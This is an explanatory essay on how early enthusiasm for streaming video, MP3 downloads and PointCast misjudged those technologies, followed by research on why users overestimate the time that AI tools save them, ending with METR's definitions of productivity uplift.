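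If people on fast lines also saw a slideshow, their own connections can't have been the main problem. The servers, the networks in between or the encoding may have caused it, but nobody seems to have recorded which. Wang and colleagues later found that faster home connections were pushing the bottleneck closer to the server. A concert was also hard for the software to handle because the performers moved and the music took up more than half of a modem user's data.

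MacManus quotes only a handful of posts, and annoyed people are more likely to write, so the posts don't show what share of the audience was unhappy. Still, these viewers were keen enough on Bowie to install special software, and several had far better connections than most of the public. They complained that night or soon after, and were specific about frame rates and equipment.

The press remained excited. Wired put Rob Glaser, the head of Progressive Networks, on its cover that October, with a profile that described his company as fighting a war with television. In February 1998, HotList, a magazine for customers of a New England internet provider, celebrated daily webcasts by U2, the Cure and the Rolling Stones. It quoted the president of a music site calling the experience "very magical", and mentioned the static and the tiny window only near the end. Anyone deciding in 1998 whether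 to put a concert online would have learned more from the newsgroup than from either magazine.

### From twenty minutes to two seconds

People who ran music sites disagreed about how patient their users were. MacManus's *State of Online Music in 1996* quotes Nick Turner, who ran the site Rocktropolis, saying that users were "happy to wait three or four minutes" for a download, and that for a video they might wait 20 minutes and make a cup of coffee. Jeff Patterson, who co-founded the Internet Underground Music Archive, and his colleague Ryan Melcher remembered getting "tons of complaints" about download times. Turner was speaking on a panel about online entertainment and was looking for advertisers, so he had some reason to describe a contented audience.

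Krishnan and Sitaraman (2013) found that viewers had very little patience for videos that were slow to start. In *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, they analysed ten days of records, covering 23 million views by 6.7 million people, from media players that used software by Akamai, a company that delivers video for websites. Almost nobody left during the first two seconds of waiting, but each further second drove away about another 5.8% of viewers. They fitted that rate only to shorter waits, but if it held for a 13-second wait, nearly two-thirds of the audience would leave before the video started.

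Viewers with better connections tended to give up sooner. Krishnan and Sitaraman paired people in the same country who had abandoned the same video, one on fibre and one on a mobile connection. The fibre viewer gave up first more often than the mobile viewer, by 38 percentage points. The method probably exaggerates this gap because it includes only people who gave up. Videos on fibre usually start quickly, so anyone who abandons one has to do so early, while someone with a poor mobile signal may still be waiting after ten seconds and can give up then. Krishnan and Sitaraman also estimated abandonment separately for each length of delay, which reduces the problem. Mobile viewers were again clearly the most patient, but DSL, cable and fibre viewers differed only slightly.

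Krishnan and Sitaraman's explanation is that people who expect fast service are more easily disappointed. Someone used to waiting 15 seconds for a video is pleased when it takes ten, while someone used to waiting one second is annoyed when it takes three. If expectations rise about as fast as quality, a service can improve greatly while its users stay about as satisfied as before. Ratings from 2001 may be an example of this. Volunteers scored 388 clips from 0 to 10, with a median of about 5, and Wang and colleagues suspected that people call their average experience a 5 whatever the conditions. The ratings still reflected quality to some extent, since clips watched over a modem scored about half as high as those watched over cable or DSL.

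Expectations can't fully explain why early users waited longer. By the 2010s a bored viewer could find another video in seconds, but in October 1997 there was only one live Bowie concert on the internet. People also waited longer for videos they valued more. In Krishnan and Sitaraman's data, viewers were more patient with films and hour-long programmes than with short clips. Nobody logged when the viewers of 1997 gave up, so the claim that patience fell from minutes to seconds rests on comparing a site owner's remark with a measurement.

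Viewers who leave quickly haven't necessarily given up on a service. In the Akamai data, 25% of viewers whose visit ended in a failure returned to the site within a week, compared with 27% of those whose visit went normally. Users who complain about a three-second delay may depend on a product far more than the users who were once amazed by it. A manager who hears more complaints about a tool in its third year than in its first therefore can't conclude that the tool has got worse.

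### Eighteen minutes for a song

Music was easier to send than video because a song could arrive slowly and then play properly. MP3, the format that made this practical, shrinks a recording by discarding sound that listeners are unlikely to notice. At 128 kbps, a common setting, a four-minute song is 30,720 kilobits, which would take nearly 18 minutes to download over a 28.8 kbps modem.

| Four-minute song | Size | 28.8 kbps modem | 56k modem at its best (50 kbps) | Cable or DSL (500 kbps) |
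|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 3.8 MB | 18 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| CD quality, uncompressed | 42 MB | 3 hours 16 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes | 11 minutes |

Downloading a song often took longer than the user's modem speed implied. Pew Research Center's *Downloading Free Music* warned in 2000 that a single MP3 could take hours over a dial-up connection. One reason is that users of Napster, the service that made downloading famous in 1999 and 2000, copied songs directly from each other's computers, so the sender's modem mattered as much as the receiver's. If four people copied from one user with a 28.8 modem, each received 7.2 kbps and the song took 71 minutes. An incoming phone call could also cut the connection, and the user might have to start again.

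Many people downloaded music despite the inconvenience. Pew Research Center's *Pew Internet Project Survey Shows 13 Million Music "Freeloaders" on the Internet* (2000) reports that 21% of the 1,345 American internet users surveyed in April 2000 had downloaded music. About 13 million adults had got free songs that they didn't own in another form. By February 2001, according to Pew's *The Music Downloading Deluge*, the share had reached 29%, close to 30 million adults, and the number downloading on any given day had doubled in six months to more than six million. Among internet users aged 12 to 17, 53% had downloaded music. New internet users were almost as eager as experienced ones, so downloading wasn't only a hobby for computer enthusiasts.

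Most early users downloaded little music. In the summer of 2000, 63% of downloaders had saved 25 songs or fewer, which would have taken at most about seven and a half hours to download at 28.8 kbps. Users also had to put up with misspelled song titles, which people used to get around Napster's filter after a court ordered it to block copyrighted songs in 2001. One Bruce Springsteen track appeared as "Bawn in the USA".

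An 18-minute wait for a song may have bothered people less than a jerky online concert because it took little of their attention. They could make dinner during the download, but a frozen picture wasted their time while they sat watching. Anyone asking users how much time a tool takes should therefore also ask whether they could do something else while it worked.

Price is the other obvious reason, since 79% of downloaders in the summer of 2000 got their music for free. They may have been as enthusiastic about free music as about downloading, and the Pew figures don't show how much each mattered. In the same survey, 21% of downloaders said they usually went on to buy the music they had downloaded, while 26% said they never did. The true number of buyers was probably lower, because people were describing their own honesty while the record companies were suing Napster.

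### Whether listeners came to like the sound

MP3 files at 128 kbps keep about an eleventh of the data on a CD. Listeners accepted that loss, and some people later argued that they had learned to prefer it. The best-known evidence came from Jonathan Berger, a professor of music at Stanford, who each year played his students uncompressed recordings mixed with versions in several other formats. LeFevre (2009), in *Are iPods killing music perception?*, reports that Berger expected students to favour the uncompressed versions, but that for rock music they preferred MP3 at 128 kbps, and that this preference grew over six years. Berger thought that young people liked the "sizzle" of the format because they were comfortable with it.

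Berger's tests were informal, and he tested different students each year. A growing preference could reflect changes in who took the class or in what they listened to. To show that MP3s had changed anyone's taste, he would have had to test the same people before and after years of listening to MP3s.

Olive (2012), in *Some New Evidence that Teenagers and College Students May Prefer Accurate Sound*, ran controlled tests with 18 high school and 40 college students. When they could compare 128 kbps MP3s directly with CD quality, they preferred the CD version in 70% of trials. These students had grown up with MP3s, so they should have preferred them if familiarity bred a liking for the sound. Olive worked for Harman, which sells loudspeakers and headphones and benefits when people care about sound quality, but that doesn't explain away the result of a controlled comparison.

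A 70% preference for the CD could also mean that students often heard no difference. Suppose that anyone who heard the difference picked the CD and anyone who didn't guessed. Students would then have heard the difference in 40% of trials and guessed in the other 60%, picking the CD in half of those. On that reading, most people in 2000 gave up little that they could hear in exchange for a download eleven times as fast. Olive's result suggests that people accepted compressed sound because it was convenient and could still recognise something better. People who tolerate a fault for years don't necessarily come to prefer it, and they may still be glad when someone fixes it, even if they have stopped mentioning it.

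### Revenue fell while the supply of music grew

Enthusiasts for online video overstated how well it worked, but sales figures could also mislead, as they did for music. According to the Recording Industry Association of America, US revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010, before allowing for inflation. Measured by sales, the industry's output had fallen by about half, even though Americans had easier access to more music than ever.

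Economists disagreed about how much of the fall in album sales file sharing had caused. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) found an effect that they couldn't distinguish from zero, but most other researchers concluded that file sharing had reduced sales. A more lasting worry was that musicians and record companies would stop making good music if nobody paid for it.

In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, tested whether the quality of new music declined after Napster. He built three measures of quality that didn't depend on total sales. One counted how many recordings from each year appeared on critics' retrospective lists of the best music. The other two used sales and radio airplay in later years. Songs normally sell less and get less airtime as they age, so if the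 songs of 2003 held up better than songs of that age usually do, he treated 2003 as a good year. None of the three measures showed a decline, and the two based on sales and airplay suggested an improvement.

Waldfogel argues that technology cut the cost of recording, distributing and promoting music at the same time as it cut revenue. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), which he wrote with Luis Aguiar, reports that the number of new recordings released each year tripled between 2000 and 2008. Most of the extra releases were obscure, but record companies are bad at predicting which songs people will like, so releasing more songs produces hits that the companies would once have rejected. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that this unpredictability made the extra releases nearly 20 times as valuable to listeners as they would have been if companies could pick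 the hits in advance.

Waldfogel's measures are imperfect, because critics' lists depend on critics' judgment and radio stations changed their own habits over the same years. He also can't observe the music that people would have made if Napster had never existed and recording had become cheap anyway, and that music might have been better still. His results show little about whether musicians could earn a living, and musicians were entitled to care more about revenue than about critics' lists. But revenue was a poor guide to how much good music listeners could get, just as national statistics can miss things that people value and don't pay for. US revenue eventually passed its 1999 peak in 2021, again before adjusting for inflation, largely because people were paying for streaming subscriptions.

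### PointCast

Early users' tolerance of the faults in web video and music downloads looks wise in hindsight because both technologies improved. People rarely discuss the faults that early users forgave in products that then disappeared. Suppose that 100 new technologies each have forgiving early users and that 20 of the technologies last. A historian who begins with those 20 will find forgiving early users for every one and may conclude that their faith was a good sign, although the other 80 technologies had such users too.

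PointCast was at least as famous as RealVideo in 1997. It was the leading example of "push" technology, which sent news to people's computers without their having to look for it. MIT's *Push or Pull?* describes how the software filled the screen with headlines and stories whenever the computer was idle. News Corporation reportedly offered $450 million for PointCast, more than 86 times its revenue over the previous year, which The Motley Fool put at $5.2 million.

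CNNfn's *PointCast founder in bid* (1999) reports that push technology had once looked like the next big thing but lost its appeal largely because users complained that it slowed their computers. It also clogged modem connections, and many companies restricted it to protect their office networks, according to InternetNews' *PointCast Merging With LaunchPad*. PointCast's revenue grew to $17.99 million in 1997, but the company lost $29.11 million that year, according to InternetNews' *Summer IPO* (1998). It planned to sell shares in 1998 but withdrew the offering. The risks it had to disclose to investors included the loss of customers because of poor performance, according to eCampusOntario's *Negotiation Failure*. In May 1999 the company was sold for $7 million or $10 million, about 2% of an offer it had turned down.

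PointCast claimed to have millions of users, but Rosenberg (1999), in *Pointcast for pennies*, wrote that this figure almost certainly included everyone who had ever downloaded the software. By April 1999 the company was claiming 1.1 million members, of whom about a third used it daily. Napster also exaggerated. It claimed 20 million users in July 2000, when Pew's survey data pointed to about 11 million. But Napster's audience was growing rapidly while PointCast's was shrinking, which a single total can't show.

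Enthusiastic press coverage was a poor guide to new products. Salon's *Let's Get This Straight* (1998) criticized the journalist Ken Auletta's long article on PointCast but relayed its main idea, "the three dogs barking rule", by which one dog barks and others join in. If one magazine praises a product and nine others follow its lead, readers have only one independent opinion.

In early 1997, RealVideo and PointCast would have seemed about equally flawed. Both sent more data than a modem could carry, and supporters of both could reasonably expect faster connections to help. By the time those connections came, people could get the same news as PointCast's whenever they wanted from websites such as Yahoo, but a live concert or a free copy of a song was still hard to get except through online video or downloads. PointCast also caused trouble for people who didn't use it. One employee's headlines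 could slow the office network, and the network manager could then ban the software. Someone who tied up his own phone line to download a song mostly inconvenienced himself and his family.

This explanation benefits from hindsight, and a clever person in 1997 could have argued the opposite. MediaPost's *distributed disaster* notes that push technology outlived PointCast, and news alerts on phones are a version of the same idea. PointCast's admirers may have been right that people would accept news they hadn't asked for at that moment, but they were wrong about the product and the timing.

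### What the enthusiasts got right

Early enthusiasm was a good guide to what people wanted. Six million Americans a day were downloading songs in early 2001 despite the waits, and people now get most of their recorded music over the internet. Koplowitz's pleasure in the feed from Mir and the Bowie fans' willingness to install three kinds of player also showed that people would go to some trouble for live video. The inconvenience people accepted, such as tying up the phone for hours to use Napster, was stronger evidence of this demand than a magazine's excitement.

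Enthusiasm was a poor guide to how well the technology worked at the time, as the Bowie fans discovered, and a mixed guide to how soon it would catch on. Koplowitz liked streaming video but thought it might never be more than a novelty. Glaser, who was selling it, was more accurate. In a February 1997 interview that GeekWire reprinted, he predicted that online video would become a mass medium "surprisingly quickly" but would not threaten broadcasters for three to five years, or perhaps seven to ten. YouTube opened eight years later. According to Nielsen, Americans first spent more time watching streaming than broadcast and cable television combined in May 2025.

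Early enthusiasm was least reliable as a guide to which companies would profit. Progressive Networks, later renamed RealNetworks, pioneered streaming, but Netflix, YouTube and Spotify built the big businesses. Napster shut down its service in 2001 and went bankrupt the next year. Yahoo agreed to pay $5.7 billion for Broadcast.com, a streaming company, and closed most of it within a few years. People who had used products that faded could lose easy access to their files. A father in Hawaii who wanted to watch his RealVideo clips again for his daughter's seventeenth birthday had to find a program to convert them.

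## Why a new tool can feel faster than it is

Viewers of the Bowie webcast could see when the picture froze, but people using a new tool at work rarely get such a clear sign that it is falling short. They have to judge by feel how much time it saves, and work can feel fast for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes. Researchers have tested several of those reasons, in some cases by giving people a tool that did nothing.

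### Novelty

A novelty effect is a change in effort, mood or performance that happens because something is new and fades with use. Schools have one of the longest records of this effect, because researchers began comparing computer lessons with ordinary ones in the 1960s. In *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980) pooled 59 evaluations from colleges and found that students taught by computer learned slightly more, liked their courses slightly better and needed much less teaching time.

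In 1983 James Kulik, Robert Bangert and George Williams pooled 51 evaluations of teaching with computers in grades 6 to 12. Computers raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. The gain was much larger in short studies than in long ones.

| Length of study | Gain in standard deviations | Percentile an average pupil would reach |
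|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 0.56 | 71st |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.30 | 62nd |
| More than 8 weeks | 0.20 | 58th |

In a 1983 review, the education researcher Richard Clark cited these figures as a sign of a novelty effect. He argued that pupils pay more attention to an unfamiliar machine, and that the extra attention wears off. He also thought the machine itself had never caused the gains. Whoever prepares a computer course usually rewrites the lessons as well, and he noted that the advantage more or less disappeared when the same instructor prepared the versions with and without the computer. Kozma (1991) quotes his claim that a medium affects learning no more than a grocery truck affects nutrition, but disagrees because some media let students do things that others can't. Unlike a textbook, for example, a computer can graph an object's motion while the student is moving it.

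The smaller gains in the longer studies are weaker evidence of a novelty effect than they look. Nobody followed the same pupils from week three to week ten. The long studies involved different pupils and courses, and a short study can more easily set an exam on exactly what the computer taught. Still, the Education Endowment Foundation's *The Impact of Digital Technologies on Learning* (2012) also concludes, from a later set of reviews, that technology can work well when used regularly over a term of five to ten weeks, but that longer use is usually less effective.

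A company that runs a four-week pilot of an AI assistant may have the same problem. If staff work harder because the tool is new and their managers are watching, careful counting will record a real increase in output, but the increase will fade. Novelty can therefore inflate the measured gain as well as the reported one. Clark's point about rewritten lessons also applies, because a team that tidies up its procedures to adopt a tool may credit the tool with a gain that the tidying alone could have produced.

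### Expecting the tool to help

Medical researchers give some patients a sugar pill because people who expect a treatment to work often feel better whatever it contains. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, used a similar method with word puzzles. They told participants that an AI would judge their stress through their webcams and adjust the puzzles' difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. In their second experiment, 75 people (after exclusions) tried 40 scrambled words with the supposed help and 40 without it, and guessed before each round how many they would solve.

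| | Puzzles expected (of 40) | Puzzles solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| With the pretend AI | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Without it | 21.1 | 24.3 |

People expected the AI to help them solve about three more puzzles, but it added none. They predicted their results with the AI almost exactly but underestimated how they would do without it. So a person can correctly predict her results with a tool and still overestimate what the tool adds, if she underestimates what she can do alone.

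After playing, participants lowered their ratings of their performance by similar amounts in both rounds, so they still believed that they had done better with the AI. In the first experiment, Kosch and colleagues told one group that the puzzles would get easier after a mistake and harder after a correct answer. The puzzles came in random order, which participants could have checked, yet this group agreed more than the control group did that the difficulty had adapted well. Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants took an easy word after a mistake as proof but didn't notice a hard one. The webcam story worked less well in that experiment, where its effect on expectations was too small to distinguish from chance.

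People can expect a tool to help them even after being warned that it makes performance worse. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 64 participants wore electrodes on their fingers and were told that an AI would use the readings to pace a task. The task was to say which of two letters had just flashed on a screen. Half the participants read that the system improved performance, and the other half read that it was unreliable and risky and had made previous users slower and more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with it. On average, they put their scores at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it, but their real scores were close to 180 either way.

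In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and some had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. These participants no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, but still expected to be faster and do better overall. An employer who introduces an assistant with a paragraph of caveats probably changes expectations less than she thinks.

The pretend AI did have a small effect on performance in that experiment. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they thought it was on and 611 when they thought it was off, a difference of 1.4 seconds over 200 letters. They were also very slightly more accurate when they thought it was on. Practice had a larger effect on speed, as responses were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

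A more recent experiment suggests a limit to the effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested computer mice using Fitts' law, which predicts how long people take to hit a target based on its size and distance. People expected to do better when a label claimed AI support, but they did no better, and this time they didn't rate their performance higher afterwards either. The paper suggests that this is because people know how a mouse feels. If so, the belief that a tool helps should last longest when the tool is unfamiliar.

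Real AI tools often help, so the expectation usually adds to an actual gain. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people normally do, but they overestimated their own scores by about four.

### Effort mistaken for time

The best-known claim that users misjudge speed comes from Bruce Tognazzini, an early designer of Apple's interfaces. He wrote in a 1989 column that people in Apple's tests consistently said the keyboard was faster than the mouse, though timing consistently showed the mouse was faster. In one test, he replaced every "e" in a paragraph with a vertical bar and asked people to change the bars back. They took about 99 seconds with the arrow keys and 50 with the mouse, but all of them said the keys were much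 faster.

Tognazzini thought that choosing and pressing keys kept the mind busy enough for people to lose track of time, while steering a mouse was dull enough for them to notice every second. His column gave little detail about the tests, and he was writing for a company whose selling point was the mouse. Later work also complicates his claim about speed. In 2005 David Lane and colleagues found that keyboard shortcuts were quicker than menus or toolbar icons for common commands, and that many experienced users didn't use them. Even so, the people in Tognazzini's test were sure about which method was faster and were wrong by a factor of two.

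In 1994 Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy examined how common such mismatches were, using 57 studies that recorded both how well people performed with a computer system and how much they liked it. People usually preferred the system they did better with, but in some cases they preferred one that was measurably worse for them, and Nielsen and Levy advised designers to be careful with satisfaction scores. Preference is thus a fair first guide to which of two designs works better, but nobody can calculate minutes saved from it.

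Tognazzini's explanation doesn't transfer neatly to AI. His typists felt fast because their hands and minds were occupied, whereas a chatbot seems to feel fast because it takes work away. Both may be true, since time can pass unnoticed when work is absorbing or when it is easy. But nobody can predict from his experiment how people will judge a chatbot, so researchers had to measure it.

### The efficiency-gain illusion

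Yu and colleagues took the most thorough measurements, in the three experiments with 2,691 people mentioned earlier. They built 24 tasks that anyone could finish in under five minutes. The easy ones included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and finding the spelling mistake in a sentence. The harder ones were longer versions, such as adding seven numbers or naming five medallists.

In the second study, one group of 600 predicted how long the tasks would take, alone and with AI, and how much mental effort they would need. Another group of 1,001 did the tasks, each person randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot, while a hidden timer ran. Afterwards they rated their effort on a seven-point scale, using a standard workload questionnaire developed at NASA.

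Yu and colleagues say that there is an illusion when the saving people predict is larger than the saving they get. Write P for a predicted time and A for an actual one. The condition is then

P(alone) − P(with AI) > A(alone) − A(with AI).

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
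| Predicted effort (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected to save seven times as much time as they did, and even the 7.5 seconds could be chance. Because the tasks were so small, the seconds matter less than where the error came from. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the illusion as the sum of two mistakes, one about oneself and one about the tool:

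[P(alone) − A(alone)] + [A(with AI) − P(with AI)].

The error in estimated time savings is 5.3 + 42.9 = 48.2 seconds. Nearly nine-tenths of it came from misjudging how long the work would take with AI, since people knew quite well how long they would take alone. The error in estimated effort savings is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 points, and all of it came from overestimating how hard the task would be without help, much as the puzzle-solvers had underestimated themselves. People who say a tool saves them time and effort may therefore be making a different mistake about each.

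Writing the request took up most of the time with AI, about 49 seconds, and dealing with the answer took another 38. The request alone took longer than the 43 seconds people had predicted for the whole job, even though 41% of the requests were pasted copies of the instructions. On the easy tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with AI.

The mistake was particular to AI. When Yu and colleagues asked people to imagine help from another participant, described as highly intelligent, the predicted saving was only about 11 seconds. People seem to remember that they would have to explain the task to a person and wait for a reply, but forget that a chatbot also needs the explanation.

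These numbers are forecasts by people who hadn't yet done the tasks. Someone who has used a tool for months may predict more accurately. The comparison also leaves out quality. Before calculating the times, the researchers removed wrong or careless answers, which were 4.7% of answers from people working alone and 2.3% of answers from people using AI. If a wrong answer is hard to fix, that difference could matter more than ten seconds.

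### Why earlier use made judgement worse

In Yu and colleagues' third study, with 592 people, using the chatbot did not seem to teach people that it was slow. Some did two tasks with AI, some did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Then everyone did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had already used it chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, against 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

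Part of the reason may be that someone who gives a sum to a chatbot sees how long that takes, but learns nothing new about how long the sum takes by hand. Nobody showed the participants a clock, and a ten-second difference is hard to notice. Time also seems shorter when it's pleasant or undemanding, as Yu and colleagues point out, so people may have remembered an easy 70 seconds as shorter than a tedious 60. When asked to explain their choice, both people who used AI and people who worked alone said their way was faster.

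Yu and colleagues acknowledge that inertia is another possible explanation. People who have just done a task one way tend to keep doing it that way. The shift in opinion was also small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants on the whole still agreed that the easy tasks were quicker by hand, so some of those who used AI must have had a reason other than speed. The experiment gave participants only two tasks' experience and tested them immediately afterwards, so it can't show how a year of use affects someone's judgement.

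People also use AI more than they think they will. In the first study, participants who were asked to imagine the tasks predicted they would use AI for 33% of them, while a separate group with a chatbot on the page used it for 47%. On five of the tasks, hardly anyone predicted using AI, but between 21% and 54% of people did. The chatbot sat just below the answer box, which probably made it more tempting than one in another window. Many office programs now put an assistant in a similar place. A worker who forgets half the times she used the assistant can't accurately estimate how much time it saved or added overall.

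These findings are for tasks that take a minute or two, done with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A faster model would help little, because most of the delay came from people typing and reading. The result could be completely different for longer jobs. Spending five minutes on a request and ten on checking the answer would save a lot of time if the job normally took four hours. But longer answers also take longer to check, and a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR found that software developers made a similar mistake on much larger tasks.

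### Satisfied users who save little time

*Beyond the Commit* surveyed engineers at the bank BNY Mellon who had used a coding assistant on real work. Most liked the tool but reported small time savings. Among the 2,754 engineers who answered both questions, satisfaction was only loosely related to time saved. The correlation was 0.34, so time saved accounted for about 12% of the differences in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

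In interviews with 11 developers at the bank, several said the assistant made them more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search online forums. One compared it to working with a co-worker. A developer could value this self-sufficiency highly even if asking the assistant took as long as asking a colleague, and the colleague would probably value not being interrupted.

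The bank's survey doesn't show whether the engineers saved as much time as they said. The same people reported their satisfaction and their time savings at the same time, and someone who likes a tool may overestimate the hours it saves. If so, even the modest savings reported are too high, and the true link between satisfaction and time saved is weaker than 0.34. Random errors in the estimates would instead make the link look weaker than it is.

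### One striking success and many small checks

A new tool can feel faster than it is partly because of how memory works. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain overall. People seem to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted.

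A new tool can feel faster than it is because one large saving is easier to remember than many small delays. Suppose that on Monday an assistant cuts a two-hour spreadsheet job to ten minutes, saving 110 minutes. Over the rest of the week, the user gives it 15 small jobs and spends six extra minutes on each, rewording a request or checking a figure. Those 90 minutes reduce the week's saving to 20. By Friday she can describe Monday's spreadsheet in detail but would struggle to name any of the 15 checks, so she will probably tell her colleagues about the 110 minutes. Her account would be true, and she would not be excusing any failures, since all the small jobs came out right in the end.

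Developers may overlook small amounts of extra work like this. *Evolving with AI* compared two years of logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 others. In the logs, the number of deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users and by about eight a month among non-users. Half of the people surveyed thought that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. A deletion takes a second or two, and few people would count them. AI users also returned to their programming window from other windows a little more often each month, while non-users did so less often. In the survey, 53% had noticed no change in how often they switched between tasks. The logs and the survey covered different people, and a deletion can be a healthy part of writing, so this evidence is only a hint.

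A user who has seen a new tool do something remarkable has some reason to trust it with a simpler job, so she checks its work less. She finishes sooner and notices fewer errors, which keeps her opinion of the tool high. If a mistake turns up a month later, she or a colleague will spend time fixing it, and nobody will connect that time with the tool.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) report on 868 scientists who write programs for their research, and the results fit this account. Among those who used AI, the best predictor of feeling productive was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Less experienced programmers also felt more productive, as did scientists who made less use of code review, testing and similar practices. Among those who used these practices a lot, experience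 made little difference to how productive they felt.

The associations are modest. The number of lines accepted explained about 10% of the variation in perceived productivity, and the survey didn't measure actual productivity. Beginners may really gain more, and people may accept more code because the tool has served them well. Some respondents also said they generated a large skeleton of a program to rewrite it. The worrying possibility is that people feel productive when they accept a lot of code and slowed down when they check it, so the least careful users give the most enthusiastic reports. O'Brien and colleagues point out that spreadsheet users have long overestimated how often the automatic results are correct.

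Not everyone relaxes when using AI. One developer interviewed for *Evolving with AI* had become more suspicious of code when AI had written it, and checked it three times. Someone who does this is aware of all the time spent checking, so their estimate of the time saved is probably more accurate than most.

### Perceived and objective results across many studies

If feelings about AI tools run ahead of results, studies based on developers' opinions should be more favourable than studies based on measurements. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports on coding assistants and classified 167 findings from those that set out to study productivity.

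| Kind of finding | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived (90 findings) | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| What researchers measured objectively (77 findings) | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Findings based on perceptions were more often positive than those based on objective measures, which were about twice as likely to be negative. The share of positive findings depended even more on how researchers reported their results. It was 81.5% when they described a general tendency without a statistical test and 53.9% when they ran a test.

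Survey wording explains part of the difference between reported and measured productivity. People are often asked how far they agree that the tool improves their productivity. Disagreeing can mean either that productivity fell or that it didn't change, so a loss may be recorded as "no effect". An employer can avoid this by offering answers that run from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no difference" in the middle.

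The review can't show how much any individual overestimates the gains, because it counts findings without weighing their size, and the perceived and objective findings often come from different studies with different questions. Wittig and colleagues call their statistical comparison exploratory because several findings can come from one paper. More than half of the objective findings were positive, which is evidence against the idea that the gains are only perceived. However, many objective measures count activity, such as commits (saved changes to the code), rather than finished work.

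Of eight findings about how developers judged the tools themselves, five were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented answers. Developers could notice the assistant's mistakes and still feel that it made them faster, so noticing mistakes doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the time lost to them.

### When less effort is benefit enough

A user might not care about the ten seconds. If AI makes a dull job easier, she might want to use it even when it saves no time, just as someone carrying a heavy box will happily wait for a slow lift. The evidence partly supports her. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to use AI, participants' reported effort fell by 0.62 points, less than the 0.90 that people had predicted.

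AI doesn't always make work feel easier, though. In the first and third studies, where people chose whether to use AI, those who did reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. People may have turned to AI for the tasks they found hardest, which would explain the result even if AI itself added no effort. Writing a clear request for a simple job can also be more tiring than doing the job.

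Whether lower effort is a good enough reason to use a tool depends on who loses time as a result. If the person who saves the effort also loses the time, the choice is hers, and it may be an excellent one for someone with sore wrists or dyslexia. It's worse for the office if she saves effort by sending a colleague a draft that he has to untangle. For an employer, lower effort is worth money if people are less tired late in the day and make fewer mistakes, or if they stay in the job longer. These claims are separate from saving time and need their own evidence.

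Making a task easier can do harm when people learn from the effort. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that the features students like best in an AI tutor, such as smooth conversation and instant answers, may undermine learning, because fluent material makes students feel they understand it. A trainee accountant who hands every reconciliation to an AI tool has an easier month, but she may be unable to spot a bad one two years later. An experienced accountant loses much less by doing the same, because she already knows how to do reconciliations.

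People also seem to judge effort more accurately than time. In the second study by Yu and colleagues, the predicted effort of working with AI (1.76) almost matched what users later reported (1.74), while the predicted time was half the real time. A manager who asks "Did it save you time and effort?" will get a single answer that doesn't separate the two. She would do better to ask how tiring the work is with the tool, which people seem able to judge, and to time a few of the jobs.

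## What to count as output

Timing a few jobs shows whether a tool makes those jobs faster, but not how much more a person gets done in a month, because people change what they work on once some kinds of work take less time. A developer who used to write two small programs a month may now write ten. Whether that makes her five times as productive depends on what the extra eight programs are for.

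Two people can study the same tool without making mistakes, yet one may report a large gain and the other a disappointing one, because they counted different things as output.

### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which a tool changes how much a person gets done, and the figure means little unless the reader knows what it counts. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three versions. "Old tasks" are what a person would do in a typical day if AI weren't available. "New tasks" are what they do once it is, including any tasks they still do by hand.

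- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift in value is the value of what she produces with AI, divided by the value of what she produced before, when she was free to choose different tasks each time.

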